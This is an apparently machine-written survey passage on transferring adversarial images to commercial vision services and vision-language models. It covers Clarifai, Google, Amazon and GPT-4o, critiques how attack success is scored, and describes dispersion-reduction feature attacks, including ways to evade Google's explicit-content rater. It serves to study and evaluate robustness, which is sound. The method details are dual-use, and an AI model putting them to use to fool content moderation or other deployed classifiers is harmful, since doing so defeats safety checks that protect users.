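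On the public networks, extra distortion on a single surrogate had barely raised the matching rate. With VGG-16's targeted images at an average RMSD of 31.5, the other four networks still gave the target label to only 1% or 2% of them. The target was among the five highest labels for 4% to 6% of the images, compared with 3% to 5% at an RMSD of 23.6. If Clarifai's model behaved like these networks, most of the rise in its matching rate from 2% to 18% came from the ensemble rather than the extra distortion. Liu and colleagues did not send the more distorted VGG-16 images to Clarifai, which would have tested this directly.

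The misclassification rate, by contrast, rises with almost any large disturbance. Liu and colleagues showed this by adding Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to the 100 photographs. For each strength of noise, they made 100 noisy versions of every photograph and tested all 10,000 images on the five public networks. The networks misclassified 14% to 33% of the noisy images at an average RMSD of 23.6, 21% to 45% at 28.0, and 26% to 55% at 32.3. Each network's error rate rose by 10 to 22 percentage points between the weakest and strongest of these levels. The gap on Clarifai was 19 points, so the size of the disturbance alone could account for a good part of it, perhaps most.

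The changes were also large by the standards of later work. The ensemble's targeted images have an average RMSD of 31, nearly twice the maximum possible under a budget of 16. The ensemble's non-targeted images, which were changed the least of the four groups, are still slightly over that maximum at 17.2. The 18% success rate for the targeted images therefore doesn't show what the same attack would achieve under a budget of 16, and any table that lists the two together should note the difference in perturbation size.

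### No noisy images went to Clarifai

Liu and colleagues did not report sending any of the noisy photographs to Clarifai, so nobody knows how much of the 57% and the 76% would have occurred with random changes of the same size.

Results on the public networks give a rough estimate of the effect of noise alone. Noise with an RMSD of 23.6, equal to that of VGG-16's targeted images, misled GoogLeNet, the most fragile of the five, on a third of the photographs. Clarifai's model would have to be much more fragile than GoogLeNet for noise to explain the whole 57%. The comparison also favors the noise explanation, because an ImageNet network is wrong if it confuses two breeds of terrier, while the label "dog" should have been enough on Clarifai. So the alteration probably did more than noise of the same size would have.

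This conclusion is only probable because the evidence comes from five convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015, all trained on ImageNet. Clarifai's model may have been more or less robust to noise than any of them. Uploading one hundred noisy photographs once each would have shown how robust it was, and the experiment is weaker without that test.

### Whether the target's meaning reached Clarifai

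Noise is a much less plausible explanation for the 18%, because random changes would not move a rose hip towards "temple" in particular. But matches could also arise by accident in a subtler way. Strongly altered photographs tend to look patterned, and models may label them as patterned things whatever the target was. On four of the five public networks, the most common wrong label for VGG-16's non-targeted images was "jigsaw puzzle", with a share of 8% to 15%. On GoogLeNet it was "prayer rug", followed by "jigsaw puzzle". Clarifai seems to have behaved similarly, since words such as "illustration", "print", "decoration", "shape" and "bright" recur in the printed examples. If the target is a comic book, "painting" will look like a hit even when the attack has added no features of a comic book to the picture.

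VGG-16's targeted images provide a fair check on how often labels matched the target by accident. Liu and colleagues gave them the same 100 targets as the ensemble's images and also altered them heavily, yet only 2% drew labels close to the target. Accidental matches must therefore have been rare at that level of distortion. They may have been somewhat more common at the ensemble's higher RMSD, but a ninefold rise would be surprising. Liu and colleagues could have made a better check without uploading more images, by comparing the labels for each ensemble image with the target of a different, randomly chosen photograph and counting how often those seemed to match. Subtracting that rate from the 18% would have given the part that the attack caused.

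The matches are also evidence against coincidence. "Insect", "invertebrate" and "antenna" for a holster, or "fish" and "underwater" for a bird in the snow, are too specific to be ordinary labels for a patterned picture. Together with the gap between 2% and 18%, which chance would hardly ever produce, they are good evidence that the target's meaning sometimes transferred to a model with a different vocabulary and unknown training data. Liu and colleagues found this "fairly surprising", which is reasonable because their attack had optimised the images for ImageNet's labels and nothing required Clarifai's model to treat "stupa" and "temple" as related.

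Clarifai's training data was unknown, and it may have included ImageNet photographs. The company could also have started from a public ImageNet network and trained it further. Both would make transfer easier, and nobody outside the company could rule them out. The test therefore cannot show that targeted images transfer between models with no training data in common.

Clarifai's 18% is lower than the held-out results on the public networks, even those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives among the surrogates. Those two networks placed the target label among their five highest for 51% and 32% of the images, respectively. Clarifai's rate was lower even though the judges accepted labels that were merely close to the target. The different vocabulary, different training data and Clarifai's preprocessing could each have contributed to the drop, but the test does not separate their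 effects.

A later paper on the same problem, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?*, suggests why tests on held-out networks overstate the attack's success rate. Researchers had mostly tested transfer between models trained on the same benchmark dataset, which the paper argues probably produced "overly optimistic estimates". The Clarifai test was an early exception, and its lower rate is what we would expect if that argument is right.

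*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, introduces the ensemble method as a way to make targeted images and then reports that it "successfully" attacked Clarifai. It gives no rates, so readers who know the experiment only second-hand could easily miss how uneven the results were. "Successfully" is a fair summary of the 76% rate at which the attack stopped Clarifai from recognising the picture, but attempts to produce a particular wrong answer failed more than four times out of five.

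## Deciding whether an attack worked when the label sets differ

Liu and colleagues could read all of Clarifai's answers because they had uploaded only 500 images. Later studies were too large for that. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) made 36,000 adversarial images of objects and sent each one to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba and Baidu, which gave them 144,000 answers to score. A study of that size needs a rule that a program can apply. Researchers have used several such rules, and two of them can give opposite results for the same answer.

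### Why the labels are hard to match

Mao and colleagues describe the problem of label inconsistency, meaning that a service's labels may be broader or narrower than the attacker's. A service may return "sport" for a baseball, or "gun" or "knife" where the attacker's model has only "weapon". The lists also differ between services, so a label translation made for Google will not work for Baidu.

Another problem is multiple predictions. An ImageNet photograph has one correct label, but a service returns several. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. For a handwritten zero, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", all above 96%, but not "zero". A person would accept both answers, but a program that checks whether the top label is "baseball" or "zero" would reject them.

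The scores also don't show which label is the service's real answer. As with Google, the scores for an image don't have to add up to 1 (the three for the baseball add up to 2.57), so 0.79 for "Baseball" is not a weak score, even though the label ranks third.

Human judges handle both problems easily because they know that "Sports" suits a baseball and "Sphere" describes its shape. But, as in the Clarifai test, a judge can be more lenient with one image than with another.

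### Comparing the service with itself

Researchers can avoid ImageNet's labels by comparing the service's top label for the original photograph with its top label for the altered version, and counting the attack as a success if the two differ. *StyLess* (2023) used this rule on Google for 1,000 photographs, because Google's service does not support all of ImageNet's categories. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used it for 100 photographs that Google had labelled correctly.

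Counting any change in the top label as a success is simple and needs no dictionary, but it measures instability more than error. A change from "Sports" to "Baseball" counts as a success, even though "Baseball" is the better answer. The rule is also unreliable when the top labels nearly tie. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) prints a Google response in which "Plant" and "Dog Breed" both score 91%. A shift of less than a point could swap them, and resaving the image as a JPEG might cause such a shift. The rule can also miss a real success. If "Plant" stayed on top while "Dog Breed" and every other label for a dog disappeared, the attack would count as a failure.

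If researchers start only with photographs that the service labels correctly, they avoid one of these errors, counting a change from a wrong label to a right one as a success. But they then have to decide which labels are correct, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, set a stricter condition for Google. They tried to remove all of the unaltered photograph's top three labels from the answer. For a photograph of a panda, all three labels concerned pandas and had scores above 95%. After the attack, no panda label remained, and Google's labels described only local details of the picture. Their attack was query-based, but the same condition works for transferred images.

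A near tie can't produce a success under this condition, but synonyms still can if the program compares exact words. Suppose the labels changed from "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball" to "Ball", "Team sport" and "Baseball equipment". All three original labels would be gone, yet the service would still recognise the picture. A label can also disappear when its score barely drops, because Google usually returns about ten labels and one that fell to eleventh place would not appear.

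For public networks, the same paper counts a changed top label as success. Its success rates on those networks and on Google therefore measure different things, so comparing them shows little about how much harder Google is to attack.

### Looking for the target in the list

Neither comparison helps with a targeted attack, where the researcher has to find the chosen label in the service's output. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) counted a success if the target appeared anywhere among the ten labels that Google returned, and manually merged classes with similar meanings. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) kept the same rule.

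*Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) gives examples that show why it is reasonable to merge some labels. One attack aimed to turn an eagle into a "geta", a Japanese wooden sandal. Google's first six labels for the altered picture included "Footwear" at 98%, "Shoe" at 95% and "Durango Boot" at 85%, but neither "geta" nor "sandal". Requiring an exact match would count this as a failure, although the attack had plainly moved the answer from birds to shoes. In another example, the target was "stage", and that exact word appeared third, at 57%, behind "Performance" and "Visual Arts".

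This rule measures whether the alteration added something the service recognises as the target. The original content doesn't affect the result, so a picture of a dog can count as a success with "Dog" in first place and the target in tenth. The rule also sets no minimum score. Ilyas and colleagues found that the length of Google's list varies with the image, so pictures with longer lists have more chances of a match.

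### Equivalence dictionaries and score thresholds

Mao and colleagues built a rule that covers both kinds of attack. For each service and each of ten ImageNet classes, they read the labels the service gave to unaltered photographs of that class and picked out by hand those that fitted. These sets of labels form an equivalence dictionary. To deal with long lists, they ignored every label whose score did not exceed a threshold.

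In symbols, a service's answer P is a set of pairs (l, s), where l is a label and s its score. M_c is the set of labels that the dictionary accepts for class c, and σ is the threshold. Then

c matches P ⇔ there is a pair (l, s) in P with s > σ and l ∈ M_c

Let c_o be the photograph's original class, c_t the class that the surrogate gives to the altered version, and P the service's output for that version. The service misclassifies the altered image if c_o does not match P. The image counts as matched if c_t matches P.

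Mao and colleagues also computed matching rates for non-targeted attacks, using whatever wrong class the surrogate gave as c_t. For these attacks, the matching rate measures how often the service made the same mistake as the surrogate. It is not directly comparable with the 18% from Clarifai, because Liu and colleagues chose their targets in advance.

An image can also be matched without being misclassified, as Mao and colleagues point out, because the original label and the target can both appear in one answer. The two rates alone do not reveal how often an attack removed the original and added the target. If the misclassification rate is m and the matching rate is t, the share of images where both happened lies somewhere between

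max(0, m + t − 1) and min(m, t)

For Google, the averages over all ResNet surrogates were about 23% and 10%, so the share could be anything from 0% to 10%.

#### Choosing the threshold

Mao and colleagues set score thresholds to discard as many low-scoring labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered photographs. They chose 50% for Google and Amazon, which gave mostly high scores, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which gave low scores to many of their labels.

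Raising the score threshold can only remove matches, so the measured misclassification rate rises or stays the same, and the matching rate falls or stays the same. An attacker can therefore make non-targeted results look better with a high threshold and targeted results look better with a low one. A threshold can also make a small change in score count as a successful attack. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a non-targeted attack succeeds if "Baseball" is the only accepted label and its score falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

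Mao and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that customers would probably do something similar, since the number of confident labels varies between pictures and customers want only a few good ones. That is plausible, but the right threshold depends on the classes, so they advise anyone using other classes to search for new thresholds. They also discourage readers from ranking the services by their results.

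The misclassification rate can also overstate an attack's success, because some photographs may fail the rule before they are altered. Mao and colleagues drew their photographs at random within each class and divided the number of misclassified images by the number of all altered images sent. If 10% of the unaltered photographs already fail, an alteration with no effect would have a misclassification rate of 10%. The Clarifai test avoided this problem because its judges had accepted the labels for every original.

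#### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too wide

Mao and colleagues also describe how a bad dictionary distorts the results. Let D be the set of all labels truly acceptable for a class, and M the set in the dictionary.

- If M leaves out some labels in D and adds none, the measured matching rate is too low and the misclassification rate too high.
- If M contains all of D and some further labels, the matching rate is too high and the misclassification rate too low.
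- As the difference between M and D shrinks to nothing, the bias disappears.

This is because adding a label to M can turn a non-match into a match but never the reverse. The bias is zero if the missing or surplus labels never appear in an answer. The proposition does not cover a dictionary that omits some good labels and includes some bad ones. The two errors then bias the result in opposite directions, and finding out which is larger requires rescoring the answers.

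The bias can be large. Suppose a researcher alters 100 photographs of baseballs. The service returns "Baseball" above the threshold for 20 of them, "Sports" but not "Baseball" for 50, and neither for 30. The misclassification rate is 80% if the dictionary contains only "Baseball" and 30% if it also contains "Sports".

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dictionaries were too wide, and the one for baseball included "sports". They argue that this does little harm because their matching rates are small and most of their misclassification rates are still significant. The argument works for misclassification, since a dictionary that is too wide can only lower the measured rate. It works less well for matching. Mao and colleagues conclude from average matching rates of 3% to 10%, all significantly above zero, that targeted attacks transfer to real services. But a dictionary that is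 too wide could produce such small positive rates by itself, because a broad label such as "sports" will sometimes appear for unrelated reasons.

Mao and colleagues built their dictionaries only from labels the service returned for unaltered photographs. Heavy alteration can make a picture look patterned or blurred, and the service may then return a correct but vaguer label, such as "Ball", which it never gave for the clean versions. The program will record an error because that label is missing from the dictionary. Mao and colleagues report that they missed very few acceptable labels, but omissions are most likely for altered images.

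### One answer scored seven ways

A constructed example shows how far the rules can disagree. Rekognition's real output for the baseball photograph was "Sports" at 0.92, "Sphere" at 0.87 and "Baseball" at 0.79. In the example, an attacker alters the photograph with "balloon" as the target label, and the service now returns invented scores of 0.87 for "Sports", 0.62 for "Sphere", 0.55 for "Balloon" and 0.41 for "Baseball".

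| Rule | Deciding fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top label has changed | "Sports" is first both times | Failure |
| Original top three labels are gone | All three are still listed | Failure |
| Original class unmatched; dictionary has "Baseball"; threshold 0.5 | "Baseball" is at 0.41 | Success |
| Original class unmatched; dictionary has "Baseball" and "Sports"; threshold 0.5 | "Sports" is at 0.87 | Failure |
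| Target is anywhere in the list | "Balloon" is listed | Success |
| Target class matched; dictionary has "Balloon"; threshold 0.5 | "Balloon" is at 0.55 | Success |
| Target class matched; dictionary has "Balloon"; threshold 0.6 | "Balloon" is at 0.55 | Failure |

A human judge could defend either result, since the labels still describe a baseball and one of them also names the target. The threshold also affects the original class, because at 0.4 instead of 0.5, "Baseball" would match again and the third row would change to failure.

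Each rule is reasonable for a different use of the service. A customer who searches a photo collection for "Baseball" with a cut-off of 0.5 would not find this picture. Someone who collects sports pictures would see no difference, and someone who searches for balloons would get a false hit. Confusion arises when a paper calls one of these outcomes "attack success" and a reader assumes another.

### How synonym lists inflate the matching rate

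The target-in-list rule depends heavily on the labels that count as the target. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, tested their attack, M3D, on Google with five targets, and printed the labels they accepted for each:

| Target | Accepted labels |
|---|---|
| Grey owl | Owl, screech owl, great grey owl |
| Goose | Goose, geese |
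| Bulldog | Dog, companion dog |
| Parachute | Parachute |
| Street sign | Signage, street sign |

Accepting "Geese" as a match for the target "goose" is harmless, but accepting "Dog" for "bulldog" is much looser, because a poodle would also match. Nearly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random sample of 100 ImageNet photographs would contain about a dozen dogs. Google would probably label most of them "Dog" even if they were unaltered, and each of those would count as a successful attack if the target were "bulldog". Accepting "Signage" causes a similar problem, since many street scenes and shop fronts contain a sign.

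The results fit this suspicion. TTP, the older attack that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, reached 25% for bulldog and 26% for street sign, but only 0% to 4% for the other three targets. M3D's rates were also highest for bulldog and street sign. The problem is how often the service returns an accepted label for pictures unrelated to the attack, which depends on more than how broad the label is. "Owl" is also a broad label, but few photographs contain an owl, and TTP scored 0% on it. Alternatively, dogs and signs may be easier targets.

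A baseline would help to separate the two. Let r be the matching rate for the altered images and b the rate for the same photographs before alteration, scored with the same list. If every photograph that matched at the start still matches afterwards, the attack has converted this share of the others:

(r − b) / (1 − b)

With r = 25% and an assumed b of 12%, the result is about 15%. With M3D's 61% for bulldog and the same b, it is about 56%. Chance matches therefore inflate measured success most for weak attacks, where researchers also disagree about whether target labels transfer at all.

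Unaltered photographs are only a partial baseline, however, because a heavily altered picture may receive labels that the clean one did not. Scoring altered pictures against targets meant for other pictures, a check missing from the Clarifai test, would help here too. If pictures aimed at "parachute" receive the label "Dog" as often as pictures aimed at "bulldog", then aiming at "bulldog" had no effect. Zhao and colleagues had five targets and could have made this comparison with the labels they already had.

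Comparisons between two attacks are more reliable than the rates themselves. M3D and TTP were scored against the same lists, so a loose list should help both about equally, and M3D's lead of 19 to 36 points is too large for synonyms to explain. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* later reused the five targets and the rule from Zhao and colleagues, so its rates are comparable with theirs but have the same weakness.

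### When the answer is a sentence

Since about 2023, many researchers have moved from labelling services to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in sentences, so there is no label set. The attacker usually wants the model to describe the image as if it were a different one, called the target image, and someone has to decide whether the description fits the target.

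Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, criticised earlier work for looking for the "main object" of the target image without defining it, and proposed a keyword matching rate instead. They wrote several keywords by hand for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake" for a child eating cake. GPT-4o then checked which keywords appeared in the attacked model's description, and was told to accept words with similar meanings, such as "chew" for "bite". The paper reports three rates, for descriptions that matched at least one keyword, more than half of them, and all of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues also checked a fifth of GPT-4o's decisions by hand.

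Another measure compares descriptions of the altered image and the target image. The model under attack writes both descriptions, and a language model rates their similarity from 0 to 1. An attack counts as successful if the rating exceeds 0.3.

A success threshold of 0.3 is low. In the instructions to the language model that compares the two texts, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme but different descriptions. The texts have the same subject only at 0.5 or above. With the 0.3 threshold, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 95% of 100 images. At least one keyword matched for 82% of the same images, more than half matched for 54%, and all matched for only 13%.

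Li, Zhao and colleagues also show how the result depends on the threshold, using 1,000 images:

| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 23.4% | 5.6% |

A quarter of the images pass at 0.3 but not at 0.4. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, and so are those at 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the language model gave only a few round-number scores. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5, an older method called AnyAttack was ahead at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% to 19.4%) but behind at 0.4 (4.6% to 5.5%).

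#### Whether the automatic scores agree with people

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) still used both measures, applying them to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three keywords per target image and the same similarity threshold of 0.3. It also compared the automatic scores with human judgement, which earlier papers had mostly not done. Three people who did not know the automatic result decided whether each of 300 answers fitted the target. The majority vote accepted 77.7% of the answers and the language-model judge accepted 79.3%. The two agreed on 93.7% of the answers.

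Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every attack succeeds, because two judges who both say "yes" almost all the time will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. On GPT-5, people accepted 92% of the answers and the language model 93%, so chance alone would give 0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.07, or about 86%. The observed agreement was 95%, and κ is therefore 0.64. Over all 300 answers κ is 0.81, which is high.

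In the published totals, the language model and the human majority differed on 19 answers, and the language model accepted five more answers overall. It must therefore have accepted 12 answers that people rejected and rejected seven that people accepted. Those 12 are about 18% of the 67 answers that people rejected, and they were probably near misses from a strong attack. Descriptions unrelated to the target seem to be accepted much less often, since the weakest attack in the 2025 comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues scored only 0% to 2%, both by similarity and for matching at least one keyword. Chance matches are thus a smaller worry here than with "Dog" for bulldog, at least on those pictures.

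The human check gives only limited support for the threshold of 0.3. It shows that people asked whether an answer fits the target are about as lenient as the language model, not that the service described the target well. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold for a version of their attack that also queries the model under attack, success on GPT-5 fell from 97% at 0.3 to 69% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. The choice of measure also changed which attack did better. On GPT-5, this version beat the 2025 attack by similarity, 97% to 96%, but lost when at least two of the three keywords had to match, 39% to 63%.

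The wording of the prompt mattered much less. Switching among four prompts, from "Describe this image." to a request for the main visual contents, changed the success rate by at most three points on any of the three models.

#### What both measures leave out

Neither measure checks whether the original content has disappeared. Under the instructions for the similarity rating, extra information should not lower the score much unless it contradicts the other text. A description that mentions both the original dog and the target's cake could therefore count as a success. Keywords can also match without any attack, as "kid" would if the original photograph already showed a child.

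Both scores measure targeted success, so they also record a failure when an attack misleads the model without making it describe the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues examined failed attacks by three earlier methods and found many vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share of vague answers ranged from 6% on GPT-4o to 76% on Gemini 2.0, depending on the method. A model that calls a clear photograph blurry has been misled, so a low score on either measure does not mean that the model described the picture correctly.

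### What a report has to state

A success rate on a commercial service is hard to interpret without the following details, and most of them cost little to provide:

- The exact rule, with every label, keyword or prompt that counts towards a match. Zhao and colleagues printed their lists, Mao and colleagues published their dictionaries with their code, and both of the papers on vision-language models give their prompts in full.
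- The threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the results at one or two other values.
- The result for the unaltered photographs under the same rule, and for targeted attacks also the rate of matches with targets that the attack was not aiming at.
- How many images lost the original content, how many gained the target, and how many did both. A single rate hides this.
- The number of images and how the researchers selected them. The similarity rate of Li, Zhao and colleagues on GPT-4o was 95% for 100 images and 87% for 1,000.
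- Who judged the answers, if people did, whether they knew the target, and how often they agreed.
- The name of the service and the date of the test, since a provider can replace its model without notice.

The service's complete answers are more useful than any of these, because a researcher can apply a different dictionary or threshold to them years later, when the model that produced them may no longer exist.

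## Attacks on internal features instead of class labels

The attacks described so far raise or lower the score of some class. This may work against a labelling service, since a change that removes "viaduct" from a surrogate's answer may also remove "bridge" from the service's. But a text reader doesn't label objects, an object detector places boxes as well as naming things, and an explicit-content rater gives only a few ratings, none of which matches any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Changing the surrogate's answer from one breed of terrier to another may not affect any of their outputs. The attacker also needs a class to start from, and a photograph of a shop sign may not fit any of ImageNet's.

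Models for different tasks can have a lot in common internally. Each layer of a convolutional network computes a feature map, a block of numbers that records how strongly certain patterns appear at each position in the image. Early layers respond to edges and lines, and late layers to things like eyes and noses. Developers often reuse the layers of a network trained on ImageNet and add new final layers for their own task. Goodman cites Faster R-CNN and SSD, two object detectors both built on VGG-16. An attack that disturbs the features these shared layers compute might therefore work on all the tasks built on them, without targeting a class label.

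### Flattening a feature map

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, start from an analogy with contrast. Objects in a photograph become hard to see when its contrast is low, so lowering the "contrast" of a feature map should make patterns hard for later layers to detect. They measure this contrast by the standard deviation of the values in the map. Their attack, dispersion reduction, repeats four steps:

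1. Run the current image through the surrogate as far as a chosen middle layer and take the feature map.
2. Compute the standard deviation of its values.
3. Compute how this standard deviation depends on each pixel value, and use Adam to move the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
4. Clip every pixel value to within 16 of the original.

The attack never uses a label or the surrogate's final answer.

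Suppose a feature map has only four values: 1, 1, 9 and 13. Their mean is 6, and they differ from it by −5, −5, 3 and 7. The squares of these differences add up to 108. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of values) gives 36, so the standard deviation is 6. To lower it, the attack has to raise the two low values and reduce the two high ones. If it halves every distance from the mean, the values become 3.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 9.5, with a standard deviation of 3. If it could remove the differences entirely, all four values would be 6 and the map would not show where the patterns are. In practice, the attack flattens the map only partly, because it can only change pixels, each pixel affects many feature values, and the budget limits every change.

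Now suppose that the next layer detects wheels by adding the last two values and subtracting the first two. Its score is 20 for the original map, 10 for the half-flattened one and 0 for the flat one. Lu, Jia and colleagues, in *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, the longer version published at the CVPR conference in 2020, turn this into a general argument. If a score is a weighted sum of the features a with weights w, a small reduction in dispersion changes the score by an amount proportional to

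−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

The covariance Cov(w, a) is positive when large weights tend to be paired with large features. This is normally true when the score is high because the pattern is present. When the covariance is positive, the attack lowers the score, whether the score is for a class, a box or a letter.

The argument is weaker for classifiers, because a classifier returns the label with the highest score and the competing scores may fall too. If a second detector in the example adds the second and fourth values and subtracts the other two, the flattening lowers its score from 4 to 2. The wheel score falls from 20 to 10, so the classifier still returns "wheel". The label changes only if the flattening is uneven or the later layers magnify it. The argument applies better to detectors and content raters, which usually compare a score with a fixed threshold.

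A later experiment casts more doubt on the explanation. *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* raises the standard deviation of a middle layer instead of reducing it, with a target of twice the original value. By the covariance argument, this should strengthen the correct score. Yet on public models for classification, object detection and segmentation, amplification did more damage than reduction in most tests. The paper suggests that the amplified features lie outside the range on which later layers were trained. If so, the damage comes from moving the shared features far from their normal values, and reducing contrast is only one way to do that.

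The choice of layer also matters. Jia and colleagues compared attacks on an early, a middle and a late layer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four public test models, two of them classifiers and two object detectors. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, attacking the middle layer did the most damage to three of the four models. With ResNet-152, it did the most damage to the classifiers, but attacking the late layer did more damage to the object detectors. Lu and colleagues give a plausible reason for preferring the middle: the budget prevents a large drop in the standard deviation in the first layers, and the standard deviation is already small near the output.

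### The test on four Google services

Jia and colleagues tested dispersion reduction on Google's labelling, object detection, explicit-content and text services. They used 100 ImageNet photographs for labels and objects, 100 pornographic images for explicit content, and 100 photographs containing text. They made the adversarial images on VGG-16 or ResNet-152 alone, with a perturbation budget of 16, and used no feedback from Google.

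The two comparison attacks used class losses. One was MI-FGSM, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues. The other, DIM, adds a random transformation of the image, applied with a probability of one half at each step. Both need a class to attack. The text photographs and pornographic images had no ImageNet labels, so for these the attacks presumably used the class the surrogate predicted.

The object detection results are in mean average precision (mAP). A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right name and the area it shares with a reference box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision summarises, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of the reference boxes a detector finds and how many of its own boxes are correct. The mAP is the mean of this score over all object names. Throughout the table, a lower number means a more successful attack.

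| Google's result | MI-FGSM on VGG-16 | DIM on VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction on VGG-16 | MI-FGSM on ResNet-152 | DIM on ResNet-152 | Dispersion reduction on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label unchanged | 41% | 39% | 23% | 37% | 49% | 25% |
| Objects (mAP) | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| Still rated adult | 62% | 57% | 35% | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| Text boxes (average precision) | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
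| Words read correctly | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 9.5% |

Dispersion reduction was the most effective attack in every case except text boxes with ResNet-152, where DIM was slightly ahead. The class losses also worked on other tasks, cutting word recognition to about 16% even though neither surrogate had been trained to recognize text. They trailed dispersion reduction most clearly on explicit content, by 22 to 30 percentage points.

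#### Google's own answers as the reference

Google's vocabulary does not match the labels in the datasets, so Jia and colleagues treated Google's answers for the unaltered images as correct. The starting values are therefore 100% for labels and 100 for objects by definition, and the drop to 23% starts from 100%. The "baseline" row in their results, with 82.5% for labels and 73.2 for objects, lists the best published results on the datasets for reference only.

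Some of the answers that counted as errors were still correct. In one printed example, Google's label for a barn owl changed from "Barn Owl" to "Vertebrate", both with a score of 99%. In another, "Turtle" became "Animal". An equivalence dictionary could have accepted both new labels. The 23% is therefore a lower limit on how often Google still gave a correct top label, and the published figures are not enough to work out the real share.

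This problem affects the text results less, because a misread word is usually clearly wrong. In the printed example, "STOP" became "STO)" and "TIME" became "TWC". But the reading printed for the unaltered image includes "HAWMER", presumably for "HAMMER". If that is Google's error and not a misprint, the attack would have counted as a success even if Google had read the altered image correctly.

The paper counted the explicit-content service as correct only if it rated an image "LIKELY" or "VERY_LIKELY" to be adult. A drop from "LIKELY" to "POSSIBLE" therefore counted as a successful attack, although a customer who followed Google's advice on manual checks would still have looked at the image. The printed example fell to "UNLIKELY". For the other images that lost their rating, the paper does not distinguish drops to "POSSIBLE" from larger ones.

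#### How much of the lead came from extra steps

The CVPR version leaves the Google results unchanged and adds tests on public object detectors and on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. These tests show that the comparison attacks on Google could have been stronger. On Google, MI-FGSM and DIM ran for 20 steps. On the public models, Lu and colleagues ran each attack with 20 small steps and again with 100 larger ones, and the longer runs did much more damage. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, for example, MI-FGSM lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 on one dataset to 28.4 in 20 steps and to 19.0 in 100, compared with 19.8 for dispersion reduction.

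The published averages understate this improvement because they combine short and long runs of the comparison attacks. Over all the detection tests on two datasets, Lu and colleagues report an average mAP of 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best comparison attack, a variant of DIM that also averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. The long runs of that attack alone average 14.7, which halves the lead of dispersion reduction from about four points to two. The lead on Google might also have shrunk with longer runs of the comparison attacks, but nobody tested images from those runs there.

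Lu and colleagues add that query fees ruled out a larger test on Google, but ten times as many images would still have been affordable. Their test took about 2,800 uploads (100 images on each of four services, in one clean and six altered versions), which would cost about four dollars at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand. Some of the services may have charged more, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

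In tests on the public detectors, Lu and colleagues raised the number of attack steps to 100 and then to 500. None of the attacks showed the overfitting that Dong and colleagues had found on classifiers.

Feature attacks may fail on networks that do not reuse public layers, since that reuse is the main reason to expect the attacks to work. *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* cites tests by Barni and colleagues on networks that detect manipulated photographs. Attacks transferred poorly between those networks, even when the networks performed the same task, and transferred worst when both the design and the training data differed. The paper attributes this to features that such networks learn from scratch for a narrow purpose. A commercial service trained from scratch on unusual data could resist feature attacks for the same reason.

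### Goodman's feature-map loss

Goodman (2020) kept the class loss and added a term for the features. The attack tries to increase

L = class loss + β · ‖F(x*) − F(x)‖

where F is the output of the surrogate's last convolutional layer and β is 0.1. The second term is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original. It grows when the features move away from their starting point in any direction, so the attack has no need to flatten them. Goodman chose the last convolutional layer because it holds the most meaningful features, and assumed that cloud services are largely built on public networks such as VGG. The experiments with dispersion suggest that a middle layer might have transferred better, although they used a different loss.

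The surrogate was ResNet-152, and the test images were 100 ImageNet photographs of cats. An attack succeeded if the service's top label was no longer "cat". Goodman reports a success rate of "over 90%" across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai in the abstract and the results, but "almost 90%" in the discussion and the conclusion.

#### What the unaltered cats show

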